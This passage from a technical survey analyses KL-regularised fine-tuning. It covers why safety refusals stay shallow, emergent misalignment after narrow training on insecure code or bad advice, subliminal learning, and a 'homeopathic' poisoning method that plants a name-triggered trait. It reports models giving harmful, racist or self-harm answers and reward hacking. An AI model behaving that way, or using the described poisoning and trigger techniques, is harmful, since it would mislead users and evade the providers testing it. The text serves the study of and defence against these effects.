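Qi and colleagues measured their curve on a fixed set of harmful answers that the tuned model would rarely write. It is therefore not a breakdown of KL(q‖a) by position, because the chain rule averages over the tuned model's own responses. The harmful answers are more informative about depth. In the example with rare recoveries, the tuned model's own responses would show almost no divergence after the first word, but harmful answers would show a large one. The low values that Qi and colleagues found late in harmful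 answers suggest that these models had not learned to recover partway through. Safety tuning that mostly affects the opening is fragile, because a response that gets past the opening continues much as it would have without the tuning.

*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern in a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B, with a divergence of about 1.8 at early positions and about 0.5 at late ones. The late value would be zero in the first-word example, but the tuned versions of these models had learned far more than when to refuse. Developers also train them to follow instructions, and a graded reward distinguishes between compliant answers. The tokens that the base model favoured more than the tuned one did were mostly punctuation, formatting and common words, which is consistent with a general change of style.

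### Why the change stays near the start

*Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?* (Young, 2026) argues that the objective itself is responsible. Young gives each finished response a harm score and tracks the score's expected value as the response unfolds. The "harm information" at a position is the average variance in this expected value due to the choice of the next token. In the first-word example, the base model's harm information is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 at the first word and zero afterwards.

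Young proves that the gradient of expected harm at each position is a covariance between the expected harm after the token and the derivative of the token's log probability. If the token cannot affect the outcome, the expected harm does not vary with the token and the covariance is zero. The harm horizon is Young's term for the point after which no token can affect the outcome. For small multipliers λ, the divergence at each position is at most proportional to λ² times the harm information. For an unrestricted tilt, it is about λ²/2 times the harm information, and summing over positions gives the λ²σ²/2 nats derived earlier for small updates.

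Young concludes that standard objectives cannot produce deep alignment, however well the optimisation works. That follows only if the first words of a response completely determine the outcome. If the base model has even a small chance of refusing after it has started to comply, and the reward counts a late refusal as acceptable, the optimal policy refuses late more often than the base model does. Shallow behaviour in such a model would mean that training had fallen short of the optimum.

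Qi, Qiu and colleagues, in *Shallow Preference Signals*, provide some evidence that outcomes tend to be settled early in a response. They truncated the responses in preference datasets at various points, trained reward models and policies on the truncated data, and found that the signal distinguishing preferred responses often lies mostly in the early tokens.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues offer a rival explanation in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026). It applies to supervised fine-tuning and to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. After the first few words of a refusal, the base model can already predict the next ones. Raising the probability of a token that is already nearly certain produces almost no gradient, so training mainly changes the words that begin the refusal.

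The two accounts agree when both the outcome and the wording are settled, but differ when a model is sure to refuse and could phrase the refusal in many ways. In that case, a reward that scores all refusals equally gives no reason to change the later words. Supervised training on particular refusals still does, because the model has yet to learn their wording.

Lyu and colleagues tested their assumption on 256 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. In Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the opening and then levelled off. They describe probabilities around 0.5 as high for ordinary language, which has many ways of saying the same thing, and present the result as support for a weaker version of their assumption. The measurements support the direction of the effect. At 0.5, however, their bound on the gradient is no tighter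 than one that holds for any distribution, so the theorem does not give the effect's size.

Bach and colleagues attribute the pattern to token position itself. They argue that early tokens receive stronger gradients because they influence all later predictions, while the signal for later tokens weakens as it passes through a longer context. If position were the main cause, moving the refusals in the training data to later positions should not help much.

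### Training on later positions

Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further on 256 harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer and a refusal. The refusal came at the start of the response half of the time, and after 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer the other half. They also trained the model to reproduce its original answers to ordinary requests.

The divergence from the base model rose substantially at later positions in harmful answers. In one set of robustness tests, the rate of harmful responses fell from 42–57% to 3–5%. In another kind of test on the same requests, it fell only from 36.5% to 18.4%. The model's win rate in a comparison of general usefulness dropped slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%. The model can evidently learn to refuse at later positions when the training data favor it, which counts against position alone as the explanation.

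Young's proposed objective has a similar purpose. It penalizes the model for failing to produce a "recovery" token, such as the start of an apology, after an opening drawn from a separate collection of harmful openings. Beyond the harm horizon, the best policy is an exponential tilt of one token, with the penalty weight at that position as its multiplier. With a penalty weight of 5, a recovery chance of 1% becomes 60%, but a chance of one in a million becomes only 0.015%. A model that almost never recovers therefore needs a much larger penalty.

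Young expects deeper alignment to require more total divergence from the base model, perhaps with some loss of fluency or knowledge. Young's calculation counts any divergence after the harmful openings at full weight. An ordinary KL penalty counts it much less, because it weights the divergence after each opening by how often the policy writes that opening. If only 1% of responses begin to answer the harmful request, changing how they continue adds only a hundredth of the divergence measured there to the penalty. The larger risk to other abilities may come from changing parameters that the network also uses for those abilities.

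Other methods also produce larger changes late in a response:

- *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares a staged form of DPO with the standard form on 200 rejected responses. Averaged over three models, its measure of how strongly training suppressed unsafe tokens rose from 3.3 to 9.0 at positions 20–100. Even standard DPO had some effect there, perhaps because its data contain the rejected responses in full, whereas reinforcement learning uses only what the policy writes.
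- Bach and colleagues first penalised, during generation, the tokens that the base model favoured more than the tuned one. The divergence rose to 10.0 at early positions and 6.0 at late ones, and harmful responses in a robustness test fell from 47.5% to 0.2%. A training method based on the same idea reduced the success rate of attacks by 48–98% across Llama and Qwen models.

Both methods also changed the early positions, so neither result isolates the benefit of the later ones.

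### What a lasting divergence means

Young extends the theory to networks whose positions share parameters, and finds that training on the opening of a response can shift later probabilities without making recovery any more likely. A high divergence late in a response therefore does not by itself show that a model is safer there, so Young proposes measuring the chance of recovery along with the divergence.

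The models in *ShallowDefend* (2026) assess a request before replying, whereas the base model begins to answer immediately. The aligned version diverges from the base model from the first token to the end of the response. An unaligned version does too, so the lasting divergence must come at least partly from the response format.

The same caution applies to *FalseReject* (2025), which trained models to give structured answers to requests that only look dangerous. On 1,000 refusals, the divergence of its Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B models stayed high beyond the first five tokens, well above that of the official instruction-tuned versions. The structured answers discuss safe and unsafe interpretations at length, so the models had learned a new way of writing as well as a new policy on refusals. In separate tests, the models' resistance to attacks stayed the same or improved, which is better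 evidence of safety than the divergence curves.

A low divergence can also be misleading, because it describes only the model's output. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's internal activations distinguished harmful responses more clearly as the responses grew longer. The signal was weak at the generated words but strong at the special tokens that normally introduce the assistant's turn, which the researchers inserted partway through the response. The model may therefore contain information that its next-token probabilities barely reflect.

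### When reasoning comes before the answer

Under the token-by-token formula, the model's probabilities change at the points where the choice of token affects the chance of an acceptable ending, whether or not those include the first word. In models that write out their reasoning before answering, these points can come much later. *Safety Alignment Depth in Large Language Models* (2025) takes a similarly general view, treating a response as a chain of states in which a refusal, once reached, should be permanent.

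Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, located this point in four open reasoning models. For each of 1,946 prompts, they generated five chains of reasoning and five final answers from each chain. Answers varied much less when the reasoning was the same. In GPT-OSS-20B, the compliance score, which runs from 0 to 1, had an average standard deviation of only 0.003 once the reasoning was fixed.

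They then chose 32 prompts for which the reasoning largely determined the outcome, and regenerated the rest of the response after each sentence. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the outcome was often settled after one sentence of reasoning. In GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI had trained to reason about safety policies, the uncertainty shrank more gradually. If these patterns also hold before safety tuning, a minimum-KL update would mostly change the opening sentence in the DeepSeek model, but would spread its changes through the reasoning in GPT-OSS-20B. With the reasoning held fixed, the final answer would stay almost the same in both models.

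*SAVeR$^2$* (2026), which trains models to reason about safety, reports a divergence that stays high throughout responses to safety prompts and low on general ones. This could reflect a decision spread over many tokens or a new style of reasoning. Regenerating responses from successive points, as Yamaguchi and colleagues did, would help distinguish these explanations.

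## Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

Training a model to behave differently on one subject sometimes changes its behaviour on many others. When two behaviours occur in the same response, the minimum-KL formula gives the exact size of this shift. For separate prompts, the formula predicts no shift unless something connects them, and researchers disagree about what the connection is.

### How a correlated behaviour moves

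The tilted distribution is q(y) = a(y) exp(λf(y)) / Z. The derivative of log Z with respect to λ is the average of f under q, so

d log q(y)/dλ = f(y) − E_q[f]

As λ rises, a response gains probability if its feature value is above the current average and loses probability if it is below. Multiplying by q(y)g(y) and summing over responses gives the rate of change for the average of any other feature g:

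dE_q[g]/dλ = E_q[fg] − E_q[f]E_q[g] = Cov_q(f, g)

This proves the earlier rule for graded rewards. It makes no difference why the two features go together.

Take two yes-or-no traits that each appear in half of the base model's responses and usually appear together. Suppose developers require the first trait in 90% of responses:

| | Base model | I-projection |
|---|---|---|
| Both traits | 0.40 | 0.72 |
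| First trait only | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Second trait only | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Neither trait | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Share with the first trait | 50% | 90% |
| Share with the second trait | 50% | 74% |

The second trait still appears in 80% of the responses that have the first trait and in 20% of those that lack it. Its overall share rises to 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74.

The base model's covariance gives only the initial rate at which the second trait changes with λ. Here the covariance is 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.15, and raising the first trait to 90% takes a λ of log 9, or 2.20. At a constant rate, the second trait would gain 33 percentage points. It gains only 24 because the covariance shrinks to 0.054 by the time the first trait reaches 90%.

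### Separate prompts and a shared author

If the first trait is bad advice on a financial question and the second is bad advice on a medical question in a different conversation, their covariance is zero, because the model samples the two answers independently. The KL penalty also applies to each prompt separately, so training an unrestricted model on financial questions would not change its answers to medical ones.

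Real networks use the same parameters for both prompts. We can picture the connection as a hidden author. A language model learns from text by many people, and it can predict the rest of a text better if it estimates what kind of person wrote the beginning. Suppose 1% of authors are careless and give bad advice 90% of the time, while the other 99% are careful and give bad advice 0.1% of the time. Bad advice then makes up about 1% of all advice, and about 90% of it comes from careless authors.

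If developers require 90% of the financial advice to be bad, the I-projection keeps the proportions of the two types within bad advice and within good advice. The share of careless authors rises from 1% to

0.9 × 0.901 + 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.81

If the new mix of authors also applies to medical questions, bad medical advice rises from 1% to 73%. The remaining careful authors now give bad financial advice 47% of the time, but their medical advice is as good as before.

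Explaining why training on finance would also change answers about medicine requires an extra assumption. A minimum-KL update made separately for each prompt would change the mix of authors only on financial questions. The behaviour spreads to medicine only if the network uses the same representation of the mix for both subjects and training changes that representation.

The figures are invented, and the result depends heavily on them. If 0.01% of authors were careless, the same requirement would raise their share to just 7%. If careful authors gave bad advice 1% of the time, the careless share would reach 43%. The model therefore predicts that misbehaviour will spread more when careless authors are common in the original training text, and less when careful authors often make the same mistakes.

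### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to answer ordinary programming requests with code that contained hidden security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming, an effect the researchers called emergent misalignment. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, mention answers that expressed racist and sexist views, and one that suggested self-harm in reply to an everyday lifestyle question. The effect was strongest in large models such as GPT-4o and much less evident in two smaller Qwen models, though other researchers later produced it in models with only half a billion parameters.

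Soligo and colleagues (2026) report in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* that experts failed to predict the result in a pre-registered survey.

Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found the same effect with several synthetic datasets and with reinforcement learning on reasoning models (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2026). They also found it in models without safety training, so the loss of earlier safety training cannot be the whole explanation. To look for a cause, they used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into many features, and compared the features before and after fine-tuning. Several "misaligned persona" features had become more active, and a "toxic persona" feature controlled the misbehaviour most strongly.

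In the original pretraining data, this feature responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues also found that it was the most effective feature for steering the original model towards misalignment. They interpret it as a simulated character with consistent traits, similar to the hidden author in the example. Fine-tuning a misaligned model on a few hundred harmless examples restored its alignment.

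*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) tests more directly whether the mix in pretraining matters. It uses small models and artificial tasks, each with an aligned and a misaligned version. For the hardest task, including more of the misaligned version in pretraining made the effects of later narrow training spread further. Relative to the change on the trained task, the spread rose from about 0.20 to 0.37. The hidden-author model predicts this increase, though the experiment does not test the model's quantitative predictions.

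### One hidden type or several

If narrow training makes one bad character more probable, models trained on different subjects should change internally in similar ways. Soligo and colleagues found that different fine-tuned models do converge on the same direction in their internal activations. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) traced such directions to individual attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Three of the five most important head locations were the same in every fine-tuned model, and restoring the selected heads to their original contributions reduced misalignment more than restoring random ones.

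Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that this agreement depends on the format of the training data. In Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, the directions from bad medical and bad financial advice had an average cosine similarity of 0.77, where 1 means the same direction. Both datasets consist of people asking for advice. The directions from medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice increased misalignment.

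They also rewrote datasets without changing the content, turning advice into code and code into advice, and misalignment fell by 52.5% on average. This is hard to explain if the model responds only to what kind of person would give such answers, although a reader might also judge an author differently if the same bad advice appeared in a program.

Other evidence suggests that more than one type is involved. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, measured eight kinds of misbehaviour across eight open models and 13 fine-tuning datasets. Models with similar overall rates of misalignment often misbehaved in very different ways. An explanation with several hidden types could accommodate this, but each extra type makes it easier to fit any result after the fact.

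Minimum-KL updating also does not easily explain the order in which behaviours appear. In the hidden-author example, the share of careless authors rises almost in proportion to the rate of bad financial advice, so the misbehaviour should spread from the start. But *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that models master the target task before they become misaligned. Stopping training early avoided misalignment in most cases and retained over 90% of the task performance. Only two of the 12 open models tested became misaligned consistently, and larger models were more susceptible.

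Seemingly minor properties of the data can matter too. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few aligned examples seemed to erase the misalignment almost at once mainly because response lengths differed between the datasets. With the lengths equalised, the models again went through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment.

### Penalties and harmless data as defences

Kaczér and colleagues compared ways to prevent the spread during training. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 5,400 subtly harmful answers from one of four subjects: code, law, medicine and security. They then asked each model eight open-ended questions in three formats each, and GPT-4o-mini scored the answers. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The defences were:

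- a KL penalty with a weight of 0.1, calculated on the training examples
- a penalty on the distance between the model's internal features and their original values
- a persona vector, which adds a direction associated with evil behaviour to the model's activations during training, so that training has less reason to move the parameters that way
- inoculation prompting, which instructs the model to be evil during training and drops the instruction afterwards
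- interleaving, which mixes in harmless examples of instruction-following, equal to 5% of the training data

They also tried a selective form of interleaving, which favours examples that deliberately misaligned models find much less probable than the original model does, and leaves out refusals. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers from the 7B model, with one run for each result:

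| Defence | Code | Legal | Medical | Security | Trained subject, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.3 |
| None | 4.0 | 25.3 | 19.8 | 26.3 | 35.7 |
| KL penalty | 0.4 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 19.2 |
| Feature distance | 3.6 | 26.8 | 20.2 | 24.4 | 36.0 |
| Persona vector | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 22.8 |
| Inoculation prompting | 1.9 | 16.5 | 9.8 | 17.9 | 34.6 |
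| Random interleaving | 0.6 | 2.3 | 4.4 | 1.4 | 35.5 |
| Selective interleaving | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 36.3 |

The first four columns of figures are for the open-ended questions, and the last is for questions on the subject of the training data. A high figure in the last column means the model still learned what was in its training data. This matters because a provider wants customers' training to work.

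The KL penalty reduced misaligned answers to the open-ended questions by 92% on average, and those in the trained subject by 46%. The penalty measured divergence only on the training examples, so its effect on other questions must have come through the shared parameters. Under the hidden-author model, the two reductions should have been roughly equal. The penalty may have worked partly as early stopping does, by keeping the language model in the phase where it has learned the task but has not yet changed more broadly.

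To measure how much the KL penalty and selective interleaving impair learning on harmless tasks, Kaczér and colleagues created OpSwap, a set of algebra problems in four tiers. The easiest tier keeps the usual meanings of symbols such as + and ×, and the three harder tiers swap them. On the harder tiers, the model scored 0–1% before fine-tuning, 30–38% after ordinary fine-tuning, 0–1% after fine-tuning with the KL penalty, and 33–38% with selective interleaving.

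A KL penalty should discourage answers to which the base model assigns very low probability, but at a weight of 0.1 it should not block them completely. Suppose the right token has a base probability of one in a million. If both terms of the loss are averaged over tokens in the same way, an unrestricted model minimises the total by giving that token a probability of about 69%, or 91% if the arguments of the KL divergence are reversed. The failure on OpSwap therefore seems to be due more to how training proceeded, or how the software scaled the penalty, than to the objective itself.

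A low starting score does not reliably predict how much the KL penalty will harm performance either. The untrained model also scored 0% on questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers, but there the penalty did no harm. Fine-tuning reached 41.6% without the penalty and 44.6% with it. In reinforcement learning on grade-school mathematics, a smaller Qwen model improved from 66.3% to 90.7% without a penalty and to 87.7% with one. A strong persona vector reduced its accuracy to 38.3%.

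Interleaving fits the hidden-author model well. Harmless answers on other subjects are evidence against an author who is careless about everything, so they make it easier for the model to restrict the bad behaviour to the trained subject. Interleaving did less than the KL penalty to keep answers coherent. Without any defence, 11–23% of the 7B model's answers to the open-ended questions were incoherent, compared with 11–15% after selective interleaving and 1–2% after the KL penalty. In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues compared seven methods that use limited alignment data and found a consistent trade-off between capability and alignment.

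Soligo and colleagues used a KL loss to show that a model can learn to misbehave on only one subject. A model that misbehaved broadly nevertheless achieved a lower training loss and was more robust to disturbances. According to *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, an account of the same research, a narrowly misaligned model became broadly misaligned when training continued without the KL loss. On this view, misbehaviour spreads because training favours solutions that use the model's parameters efficiently, and the KL divergence between output distributions does not measure that efficiency.

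### Subliminal learning and the timing of the penalty

A trait can also spread through data that seem unrelated to it. Cloud and colleagues described this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. For example, researchers tell a teacher model that it loves owls and have it write sequences of numbers. A student model fine-tuned on those numbers becomes more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal. The effect requires the teacher and student to start from the same parameters. If the numbers carried ordinary evidence about their author, a student with different starting parameters should also be able to use it, so inference about a hidden author, learned from text, explains the effect poorly.

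Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, tested a KL penalty whose weight stayed at 1 for the first of three passes through the data, then fell steadily to zero. Across five models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, training on number sequences raised the probability of the target animal by an average of 3.0 percentage points without the penalty and 0.2 with it. When the teacher wrote solutions to mathematics problems instead, the rises were 3.3 points without the penalty and 0.9 with it. The students' accuracy on such problems improved by 23.0 points without the penalty and 22.2 with it.

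The penalty was KL(base‖model), the reverse of the usual order in reinforcement learning. If the penalty has weight w, the training distribution is d and the base model is a, the best unrestricted model is (d + wa)/(1 + w), ignoring the rescaling of probabilities that Yanagisawa and colleagues applied. This is a weighted average of the data and the base model rather than a tilt of the base model. Once w reaches zero, the best model is the same as in ordinary fine-tuning, so any lasting benefit must come from the path that training took.

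A second experiment shows how much the path can matter. Yanagisawa and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics solutions in French, then asked it questions in English:

| Penalty | Responses in French | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.5% | 29.3% |
| None | 74.6% | 59.1% |
| First pass, then decaying | 5.5% | 51.8% |
| First pass only | 7.3% | 56.4% |
| Last pass only | 39.1% | 42.0% |
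| Constant | 4.3% | 38.2% |

The French percentages for the trained models are averages over all of training, so a penalty that starts late will score badly even if it eventually works. The result for a penalty applied only during the first pass is more informative, because the model seldom answered English questions in French even though two thirds of its training had no penalty. By contrast, the narrowly misaligned model described above lost its restriction when the penalty ended. Yanagisawa and colleagues could not reliably transmit misalignment through subliminal learning, so they could not test whether an early penalty also prevents that transmission.

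### Shared tokens in the prompt

Every conversation with a chat model contains the same formatting around the user's words, such as a default system prompt and tokens that mark whose turn it is. In *The Piggyback Hypothesis of Generalization*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues propose that fine-tuning attaches the new behaviour to these shared tokens, which then carry it into every other conversation.

Researchers fine-tuned models on bad financial advice and tested them on unrelated questions, scoring their answers on a scale where 100 meant full alignment. When they replaced ten tokens before the user's question with similar ones, Qwen2.5-7B's average score rose from 39.7 to 73.2. When they replaced tokens in the question instead, the score was 36.7. In a more direct test, they let the fine-tuned model process the question normally but gave it the original model's stored attention data for the tokens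 before it. Qwen2.5-7B's score rose to 86.5, and Llama-3.1-8B's rose from 40.8 to 90.4.

The tokens that carry the behaviour vary. In Qwen3-8B, they were the tokens after the question, and removing all the tokens before the question during training shifted the behaviour to the later tokens. The hypothesis is also compatible with a hidden author, since a model could represent the author's character at these tokens. Zhao and colleagues mention this possibility but did not test it.

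Harmless behaviour can spread through the same mechanism. After Llama-3.1-8B was fine-tuned to answer factual questions with a name or a short phrase, it also answered general questions briefly, in 17 words on average. Restoring the original attention data for the opening tokens raised the average to 253 words. This suggests that narrow fine-tuning generally affects behaviour outside the training task, and that misalignment is the most worrying example.

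Zhao and colleagues then penalised changes to the attention data at the shared tokens during training. On Llama-3.1-8B, with bad legal advice as the training data, they compared this with KL penalties:

| Method | Alignment on general questions | Alignment on legal questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 47.5 | 13.3 |
| Interleaved harmless data | 64.1 | 15.3 |
| KL penalty on the training data | 66.5 | 19.5 |
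| KL penalty on harmless data from elsewhere | 68.8 | 20.3 |
| Penalty on the shared tokens | 85.6 | 27.7 |

A low score on legal questions means the model learned the bad advice. The penalty on shared tokens gave the best combination of results, though the model learned the legal data less completely. The two KL penalties gave surprisingly similar results, even though only the second measures divergence on other subjects.

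### Clean data that strengthens a hidden trait

Interleaving adds harmless examples, but Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that harmless examples can also make a bad dataset more effective. They instructed Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A student model trained on these lists never answered ordinary questions in German. When they added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for users with other names or no name, the student answered in German 72% of the time when a question mentioned Michael, and never when it mentioned another name.

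The extra training does not explain the change. Training on the original 5,000 lists for the same number of steps produced no German, and training on twenty times as many such lists produced at most 4% German. The effect disappeared when Clarke and colleagues either removed the names or replaced all the clean number lists with general instruction data.

Their explanation is that in the first dataset the name always appears with the number task, so training can attribute the German to either one. It attributes it to the task, which is absent from ordinary questions. The clean lists contain the task without the German, leaving the name as the only thing that distinguishes the two groups. In the regression model they use to illustrate this, the share of the trait that appears when a user mentions the name is

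L = 1 / [1 + v/P + v/(u + sC)]

where P and C are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and s measures how similar the tasks are. The penalty for departing from the original model has the same effect as u extra examples with only the task and v with only the name. With their illustrative values of 50 for u and 1,500 for v, L rises from 3% to 76% as C goes from zero to 100,000. The formula reproduces the general shape of the results, but it does not explain why a large enough number of poisoned examples can work alone.

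Misalignment showed the same pattern on a smaller scale. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on examples of reward hacking, in which a model satisfies the grading criterion but not the purpose of the task. These examples included an instruction asking for this behaviour, as in inoculation prompting. When the model was trained only on these examples, 6.7% of its responses to other questions were misaligned under the instruction, compared with 4.3% before training. When 80% of the examples were instead the original model's honest answers under a normal prompt, the rate rose to 15.7% under the instruction and was 4.5% under the normal prompt.

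A provider that tested only ordinary prompts would therefore miss the change. Kaczér and colleagues tested interleaving without such a cue, so their low rates do not rule out misbehaviour that appears only when a prompt resembles the harmful training data.

### Did anyone predict the spread?

The best forecasts so far come from reading the training data. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) collected results from 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of failure, such as deception and flattery. For each combination of model, dataset and failure, the forecaster estimated whether fine-tuning would significantly increase the failure on multiple-choice questions. The test used models and datasets absent from the forecaster's training.

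Their forecaster scored 0.801 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. It combined how often that failure had emerged in other runs, two ratings from a language model that read the dataset, and how often the target model already chose the bad answer. It made this prediction before training, but little of its accuracy came from the target model, whose rate of bad answers scored only 0.410 when used alone. That result does not refute the covariance law, which concerns how two behaviours vary together, not how common one of them is.

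Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, used the untrained model more directly to predict the effects of training. They averaged its internal activations over the training data, added the average to its activations on test questions, and observed how its answers changed. In Qwen3-14B, they predicted that a preference for pandas would rise from 13.4% to 25.8%, and training raised it to 30.0%. They predicted 22.0% for Ronald Reagan as a favourite leader, but training produced 98.4%. For New York as a favourite place, they predicted a rise from 75.8% to 83.0%, but training reduced it to 3.4%. They also tried several strengths for the added activations and reported the best result as the prediction, so even the successes are less impressive.

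To find out which prompts the misbehaviour would reach, Li and colleagues measured how far each of 822 prompts was from the training data in the original model's activations. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to the training data received more harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across 12 combinations of model and dataset. They calculated this correlation on groups of up to 20 prompts, at the network layer that gave the best result, so it is probably weaker for single prompts. Models instructed to act evil showed no such trend. A model that had adopted one bad character and behaved the same way everywhere would not show it either, so the finding favours the explanation that misbehaviour spreads through similarity between prompts.

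In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) trained two models to stop refusing requests in one domain. The models also refused less often in other domains, especially those that their early layers represented similarly to the trained domain.

Some of this variation is visible before fine-tuning. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that pretrained and misaligned models' scores on the same questions had an average correlation of about 0.3 in their two larger sets. They also report that predictions from the original models' activations accounted for 22–52% of the variation in scores after fine-tuning. But they needed the fine-tuned model's scores on other questions to fit these predictions, so this was not a forecast of whether the misbehaviour would spread.

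None of these studies derived the spread from correlations between behaviours in the base model. For now, the hidden-author model is an after-the-fact explanation, with some support from the persona features and the artificial pretraining experiment. To test it in advance, a researcher could place a bad answer to a financial question in the original model's context, ask a medical question, and measure how often the answer is bad, then repeat this with a good financial answer. In the invented example, the two rates would be 81% and 0.2%. Weighting them by 0.9 and 0.1 gives a forecast of 73% bad answers to medical questions after training, which the researcher could record before fine-tuning begins.

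## Later training stages and the loss of earlier behaviour

Developers usually tune a model in several stages, each starting from the model the previous stage produced. A later stage can unintentionally undo part of what an earlier one achieved. Even ideal minimum-KL updating has this problem, because the same requirements can give different results when applied in a different order.

### Two requirements in sequence

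In the earlier example of two correlated traits, raising the first from 50% to 90% also raised the second from 50% to 74%. Suppose the developers then add a training stage that returns the second trait to 50%. The update multiplies the probability of every response with the second trait by 0.50/0.74, and that of every other response by 0.50/0.26. Most responses with the first trait also have the second, so the first trait falls from 90% to 83%.

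In the reverse order, the requirement on the second trait comes first and changes nothing, because that trait is already at 50%. Raising the first trait to 90% then also raises the second, to 74%. In either order, the requirement applied last is met exactly and the earlier one is not.

Repeating the two updates in turn solves the problem:

| Step | First trait | Second trait | Divergence still to cover, in nats |
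|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50% | 50% | 0.520 |
| Set first trait to 90% | 90% | 74% | 0.152 |
| Set second trait to 50% | 83.3% | 50% | 0.021 |
| Set first trait to 90% | 90% | 53.4% | 0.003 |
| Set second trait to 50% | 89.4% | 50% | below 0.001 |

The last column is KL(p‖q), where q is the current distribution and p is the I-projection of the base model onto both requirements at once. Since p meets whichever requirement comes next, the Pythagorean identity applies at every step:

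KL(p‖old q) = KL(p‖new q) + KL(new q‖old q)

Each update therefore reduces the remaining divergence between p and the current distribution by exactly the divergence of that update. The remaining divergence cannot fall below zero, so the updates must shrink, and the sequence converges to a distribution that meets both requirements. Every update is a tilt on one of the two features, so the limit is a tilt of the base model on both and is therefore p. The argument assumes that the two requirements are compatible. Statisticians use the same procedure, called iterative proportional fitting, to adjust survey tables to known totals.

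### Rewards that add

Order does not matter if the developers fix the multipliers instead of the targets. Let the first stage use reward r₁ and penalty weight β₁, and the second use r₂ and β₂. If the second stage measures divergence from the first stage's result, the ideal outcome is

q(y) = a(y) exp(r₁(y)/β₁ + r₂(y)/β₂) / Z

Because the exponents add, running the stages in either order, or using the combined reward in a single stage, gives the same result. In the example, the first stage multiplies the odds of the first trait by 9, and the second multiplies the odds of the second trait by 0.35. In either order, the first trait ends at 83% and the second at 50%. With fixed targets, the results differed because the factor for the second trait was 0.35 in one order and 1 in the other.

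The rewards from the two stages add only if the reference model, from which the penalty measures divergence, is reset to the first stage's result before the second stage begins. If the second stage still uses the original base model as the reference, its ideal outcome on the same prompts is a(y) exp(r₂(y)/β₂) / Z, which does not depend on the first reward.

Training stages often use different prompts, such as mathematics problems in one and conversations in the next. In that case, an unrestricted model trained in stages would end up the same as one trained on everything together, so any difference must come from the network's shared parameters or the training procedure.

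### Staged and joint training compared

The differences can be large. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO on 5,000 problems from each of several subjects. The table gives its accuracy, in per cent, after the best and worst orders they report for three subjects, and after joint training:

| Training | Mathematics | Science | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
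| A separate model for each subject | 82.8 | 38.3 | 88.1 |
| Logic, then mathematics, then science | 84.0 | 36.7 | 87.3 |
| Science, then mathematics, then logic | 78.2 | 27.0 | 63.8 |
| All three together | 80.4 | 40.0 | 95.4 |

Joint training had the highest average, though the best sequential order scored higher in mathematics. With only two subjects, training on mathematics and then science gave 83.3% in mathematics and 40.8% in science, while the reverse order gave 77.8% and 25.4%.

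The 63.8% in logic is harder to explain as the loss of an earlier skill, because logic was taught last. An I-projection always satisfies the latest constraint, but here the earlier stages seem to have made the last subject harder to learn.

Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*, found that training Qwen-2.5-7B on mathematics after conversation sharply reduced its conversation score. When mathematics came first, the model finished 9.6 points below one trained only on conversation. They attribute this gap to the fact that training on mathematics usually makes a model's responses less varied, which leaves later training with fewer alternatives to reinforce.

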